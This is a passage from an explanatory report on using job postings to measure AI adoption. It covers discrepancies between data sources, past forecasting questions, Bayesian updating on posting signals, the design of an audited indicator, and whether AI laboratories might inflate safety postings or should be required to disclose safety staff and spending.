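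In its letter, Indeed also puts the AI share of postings in the information sector at 36%, without giving a source or a definition. Stanford HAI's AI Index reports 7.8% for that sector in 2024 and 13.2% in 2025. An official who saw only Indeed's figure might think AI hiring was several times as common as the AI Index indicates. Governments could avoid this by asking anyone who submits a posting figure to include the search terms, the dates and the source of the postings.

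### Forecasting questions about postings

Few forecasting questions concern AI postings. The clearest examples are three in the archive of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has now closed. Forecasters predicted how many US postings would require machine learning skills, according to Burning Glass data. For the third quarter of 2020, the median forecast was 37,271 and the actual figure was 39,364, an error of about 5%.

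The crowd did much worse on the last question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many U.S. job postings requiring machine learning skills will be published* (2021), which covered the second half of 2021. The actual total was above 130,000, an outcome to which the 108 forecasters gave only a 9% chance. They gave a 38% chance to a total between 90,000 and 110,000, and their combined forecast had a median of around 103,000. Employers had placed 60,006 such postings in the first quarter of 2021, so doubling that number to cover two quarters would have given a closer forecast of 120,000.

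The surprise shows that the number of postings can be hard to predict even a few months ahead, and even when forecasters don't have to infer AI use from it. One surprise doesn't show that the forecasters were badly calibrated, since events with a 9% chance should happen about one time in eleven.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing* divides companies' AI publications by their postings for researchers with machine learning skills. The ratio fell, and the trend was similar without Amazon, which had grown unusually quickly. Companies may have become more secretive, or they may have advertised for researchers who hadn't yet been hired or had time to publish. A forecaster would need to know the usual delay between an advertisement and a paper to choose between these explanations.

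Researchers have also used postings to make a much longer-term judgement about whether a new technology is likely to become general-purpose, meaning that it would spread through much of the economy as electricity did. Managers and governments need this judgement before the technology's effects appear in economic statistics. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis compared their posting-based method with existing ones based on patents, and judged machine learning and related data science relatively likely to qualify. Taska worked for the company that supplied the posting data.

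Current forecasting projects mostly ask about AI use or employment directly. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026) had no question about postings on 5 December 2026. It had one on the share of US workers who would use AI daily, and the median forecast was 52% for 2030 and 67% for 2035, compared with Metaculus' figure of 15% for May 2026. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks what share of US work hours will be assisted by generative AI. According to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, the answer will come from a St. Louis Fed study or a similar one.

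Indeed Hiring Lab runs a panel that forecasts the total number of job postings. In its first round, in July 2026, 120 economists and other experts expected, on average, that Indeed's US postings index would fall 1.4% in the year to June 2027. The panel also answers questions about AI's effects on jobs and wages, but it has published no forecast of the AI share of postings.

Forecasters have good reason to prefer questions about AI use, which are closer to what they want to know, but a question about 2030 gives them no feedback for years. A question about next quarter's job postings would soon show whose reasoning was better. It would need to specify the search terms and the date the data will be downloaded. Otherwise, forecasters would also have to predict whether the data provider will change its skill list.

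### How far to update

Lightcast itself acknowledges that job postings "won't give us the full picture on AI", while calling them one of the best signals available. Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a forecaster should learn from such a signal:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the signal if the claim is true ÷ chance of the signal if it is false).

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the use of AI agents in an industry doubled last year, and then learns that agentic postings there doubled. The forecaster estimates an 80% chance that postings would double if use had doubled, and a 50% chance that they would double even if it had not, because employers might be following a fashion, adding boilerplate or planning projects that never start.

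The odds that agent use doubled rise from 1 to 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6, which is a probability of about 62%. To see why, suppose agent use doubled in 100 of 200 industries. If postings doubled in 80 of those 100 industries and in 50 of the other 100, then agent use doubled in 80 of the 130 industries where postings doubled, or about 62%.

Suppose instead that the forecaster has an audited measure, for which people have checked samples of the postings and removed mentions that have nothing to do with the job. This stricter measure doubles in only 70% of the industries where use doubled, but also in only 20% of the industries where use did not double. The odds are then 0.7 ÷ 0.2, or 3.5, and the probability rises to about 78%. The audited measure misses more real increases, but a doubling in it is stronger evidence because it gives far fewer false alarms.

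The result also depends on what the forecaster believed beforehand:

| Probability before | After raw postings double | After the audited measure doubles |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 29% | 47% |
| 50% | 62% | 78% |
| 80% | 86% | 93% |

An official who starts with a probability of 50% and would fund a retraining programme only if it rose above 75% should therefore act on the audited measure but not on the raw count.

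With these assumptions, a forecaster using raw data should change their estimate more when postings fail to double than when they double. Postings would fail to double in 20 of the 100 industries where use doubled and in 50 of the others, so a failure to double would lower the probability that use doubled from 50% to 29%, while a doubling would raise it only to 62%. A failure to double is more surprising if fashion alone often makes postings double.

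A second count of the same advertisements adds little evidence about agent use. If Indeed's agentic postings have doubled, Lightcast's probably have too, whether or not agent use has. Suppose Indeed's have doubled, and the chance that Lightcast's have too is 90% if use doubled and 85% if it didn't. Learning that Lightcast's have also doubled then raises the probability that use doubled only from 62% to 63%. A forecaster who treated the two sources as independent would multiply the odds by 1.6 twice and reach 72%.

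A change in the rules can make a rise in postings that mention AI useless as evidence of AI use. If a law like Ontario's made a doubling in those postings 80% likely whether or not AI use had doubled, a forecaster who had put the chance of doubled use at 50% should leave it there.

All these percentages are invented, and nobody has published the data needed to measure them. A forecaster can still write down two such percentages before looking at the latest figures. Doing so makes it harder to convince oneself afterwards that postings would never have risen without a rise in AI use.

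### Building a better indicator

A statistics office or research group could build an indicator that gives fewer false alarms by starting with a fixed panel of employers, for example 2,000 chosen at random within each size group and industry. Following the same employers keeps the count from rising just because a job site has gained customers or started copying another website. Employers that post nothing stay in the panel, so analysts can tell a company that isn't hiring from one that has dropped out of the source.

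The panel would become out of date because it would contain no companies founded after it began, and new companies may use AI agents heavily. The office could replace a fifth of the employers each year and measure both the old and new panels for one quarter, so that it can join the two series without counting the difference between the panels as growth.

The office would classify every posting twice, once with a vocabulary that stays fixed for several years and once with a vocabulary that it updates regularly. This would help staff distinguish new demand from changes in wording. If the updated count rose by 40% and the fixed one by 10%, staff could read the postings that matched only the updated vocabulary. Those postings might be for a new kind of job, or for a familiar job under a fashionable name.

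It would also help to count people who build AI separately from people who use it. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* uses a classifier trained to find jobs that contribute directly to developing AI systems, and applies it to US postings from January 2010 to February 2026. A forecaster interested in future products might track these jobs, but would want data on users to study the spread of AI through offices.

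Next, the office would delete boilerplate such as company descriptions and recruiting notices. It should also keep the raw count, because comparing it with the cleaned count would show how much of the increase came from boilerplate.

Staff would then check a sample each quarter. Suppose the panel places 50,000 postings in a quarter and the software flags 1,500 as being about AI. Staff read 400 of these and find that 320, or 80%, are correct, which implies that about 1,200 of the 1,500 are. To find AI jobs that the software missed, they search the postings it didn't flag for looser terms such as "automation", which appear in 3,500 of them. They read 400 of those and find 20 AI jobs, or 5%, which implies that the software missed about 175. The estimated total is 1,375 AI postings.

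In the next quarter, the software flags 1,800 postings, but more companies have added vague phrases about AI, and only 70% of those postings were flagged correctly.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Postings flagged | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Correct, out of 400 read | 320 | 280 |
| Estimated correct hits | 1,200 | 1,260 |
| Estimated missed postings | 175 | 175 |
| Estimated AI postings | 1,375 (± 95) | 1,435 (± 110) |
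| Share of 50,000 postings | 2.75% (± 0.19 points) | 2.87% (± 0.22 points) |

The raw count rose by 20%, but the corrected count rose by only 4%. That is an estimated increase of 60 postings, with a margin of error of about 145, so the true number may not have risen at all. These margins account only for chance in which postings staff read. They don't account for AI jobs whose postings contain none of the looser terms, or for disagreements about what an AI job is. The office could measure those disagreements by having two people label each posting separately.

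One person could read 800 postings in about 27 hours, at two minutes each. That is a small amount of work for a statistics office, and much less than surveying thousands of businesses.

The office would publish the number of AI postings, the total number of postings and the AI share, each with its margin of error.

Finally, it would survey the same employers about their use of AI. Bank Underground partly did this when it compared its measure of AI exposure, though not the postings themselves, with adoption reported in two business surveys. The correlations were 0.68 and 0.85, but they were based on only 15 and 14 data points respectively, so the 0.68 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. If a survey covered each employer in the panel, researchers could measure the two percentages that the forecaster above had to guess: how often postings had doubled among employers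 whose AI use had doubled, and how often they had doubled among the rest.

### Who can check the count

Even counts based on one supplier's data can differ for reasons that outsiders can't trace. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) uses Lightcast data and shows 1.12 million US postings that required AI skills in 2025, or 2.8% of all postings. Stanford HAI, also using Lightcast data, counted 170,881 AI postings in California and put them at 17.18% of US AI postings. That implies about 995,000 nationwide, which makes PwC's number about an eighth higher.

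PwC also reports that AI postings increased by about 472,000, or 66%, from 2024 to 2025. Those two figures imply a 2025 total of about 1.19 million, not 1.12 million. A late revision to one chart, for example, may explain the difference. To check, a reader would need PwC's skill list and the version of the database it used.

Publishing the search terms solves part of the problem. CSET put the full list for *U.S. Demand for AI-Related Talent* online, although the Burning Glass postings remained private. Donaldson also promises to set out the full search strategy so others can repeat it. Anyone repeating it would still need to pay for access, and Lightcast's monthly reclassification means the same search might return different postings. Some researchers, including Wiese and colleagues, can't publish their terms at all.

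Our World in Data offers the AI Index percentages as a free download, with the code that prepares them for its charts. Anyone can reproduce the charts, but not the most important step, deciding whether a posting is about AI.

Errors in the underlying data are another reason for independent checks. Meisenbacher and colleagues cite earlier findings that the education, occupation and experience fields in Burning Glass data were less than 80% accurate. Those findings date from 2019 or before, and Lightcast may have improved the data since, but customers can't easily confirm this. Mistakes in the occupation field would affect any comparison of AI demand between occupations, even if the AI labels were all correct.

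Public collections of postings partly solve this problem. Meisenbacher and colleagues published tools for the National Labor Exchange's postings that other researchers can test and run. They also built monthly figures by occupation, industry and state for 2015 to 2025. Their categories come from O*NET, the US government's public database of occupations, so the results are easier to compare with official statistics than results based on a company's private skill list.

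These postings cover only the United States, and researchers still need permission to use the full text. O*NET also changes slowly, so it describes established jobs better than new work with AI agents. A government that buys commercial data could fill some of the gaps by securing in its contract the right to publish the search terms, keep a copy of the data behind each official figure, and allow approved researchers to rerun the count in a secure facility.

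### When postings become a target

If regulators, investors or journalists judged AI laboratories by their safety postings, the laboratories would have a reason to post more of them. Advertising a job on its own website costs a laboratory almost nothing, while employing a safety researcher requires a salary, computing power and a manager's time. A laboratory could keep twenty safety jobs open all year and truthfully say that it is looking for candidates, while setting the standard so high that hardly anyone qualifies.

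It could also rename jobs it already planned to advertise. A "content policy analyst" could become an "AI safety analyst" with no change in duties. Both tactics are examples of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

No published study appears to have found an AI laboratory doing this. But employers already mention AI in ways that give little information about the job, even though no official score rewards them for it. Indeed Hiring Lab describes a possible difference between a company's "AI style" and its "AI substance". Companies could similarly use safety postings to impress customers, recruits and governments.

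Public scoring could make safety postings less informative by leading laboratories to post more in years when their safety teams don't grow. Suppose that postings double in 70% of the years when a laboratory's safety team grows substantially and in 30% of other years. If a forecaster initially puts the probability of substantial growth at 50%, a doubling raises it to 70%. If public scoring increases the 30% to 60%, the same doubling raises the probability to only 54%.

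Researchers can make it harder for companies to get credit for safety jobs they never fill by recording how long each job stayed open and looking for people who later listed it on a public professional profile. If a laboratory posted thirty safety jobs and had no visible new safety staff after a year, it would be reasonable to ask why, although some employees keep their profiles private. It would also help to give postings little or no weight in any public score and use them mainly to decide what to ask the company.

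### Disclosure of staff and spending

Policymakers could measure safety work more directly by requiring AI laboratories to report how many people work on safety and how much they spend on it. Voluntary requests have produced little, since only one company gave the Future of Life Institute a number for its safety staff. A legal requirement could cover every large developer and penalize false reports to a regulator, whereas companies usually face no penalty for advertising jobs they never fill.

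The law would have to define safety work, and the number of safety staff could vary severalfold depending on the definition. For example, a laboratory might have 40 full-time alignment researchers, 60 evaluation staff who spend half their time testing for dangerous abilities, and 100 information security staff. It would have the equivalent of 40 full-time safety staff if the law counted only alignment research, 70 if it also counted the time spent testing for dangerous abilities, and 170 if it counted information security as well.

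Spending is even harder to divide. The same laboratory might spend $30 million on safety researchers and their experiments, and $100 million on a stage of training that makes its model both more useful to customers and less likely to give dangerous answers. Either $30 million or $130 million would be a defensible figure for its safety spending. A strict rule might leave out valuable work, while a loose one would let companies count much of their ordinary product development as safety.

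Companies could also relabel work in their disclosures, as they could in postings. Reporting separate figures for alignment research, evaluations, misuse prevention and security would reduce the benefit of relabelling, because moving staff into one category would visibly reduce another. The regulator could keep the definitions fixed for several years and have auditors compare the figures with payroll records, internal budgets and logs of computing use. Auditors would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a safety project, and access to information that laboratories consider commercially sensitive.

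A government could instead collect the figures confidentially and publish only industry totals. Companies would then have less reason to exaggerate, because the public would never see their individual figures. But with so few large laboratories, a competitor might be able to work out another company's figure from the total, and the public would not know which laboratories had invested the least in safety.
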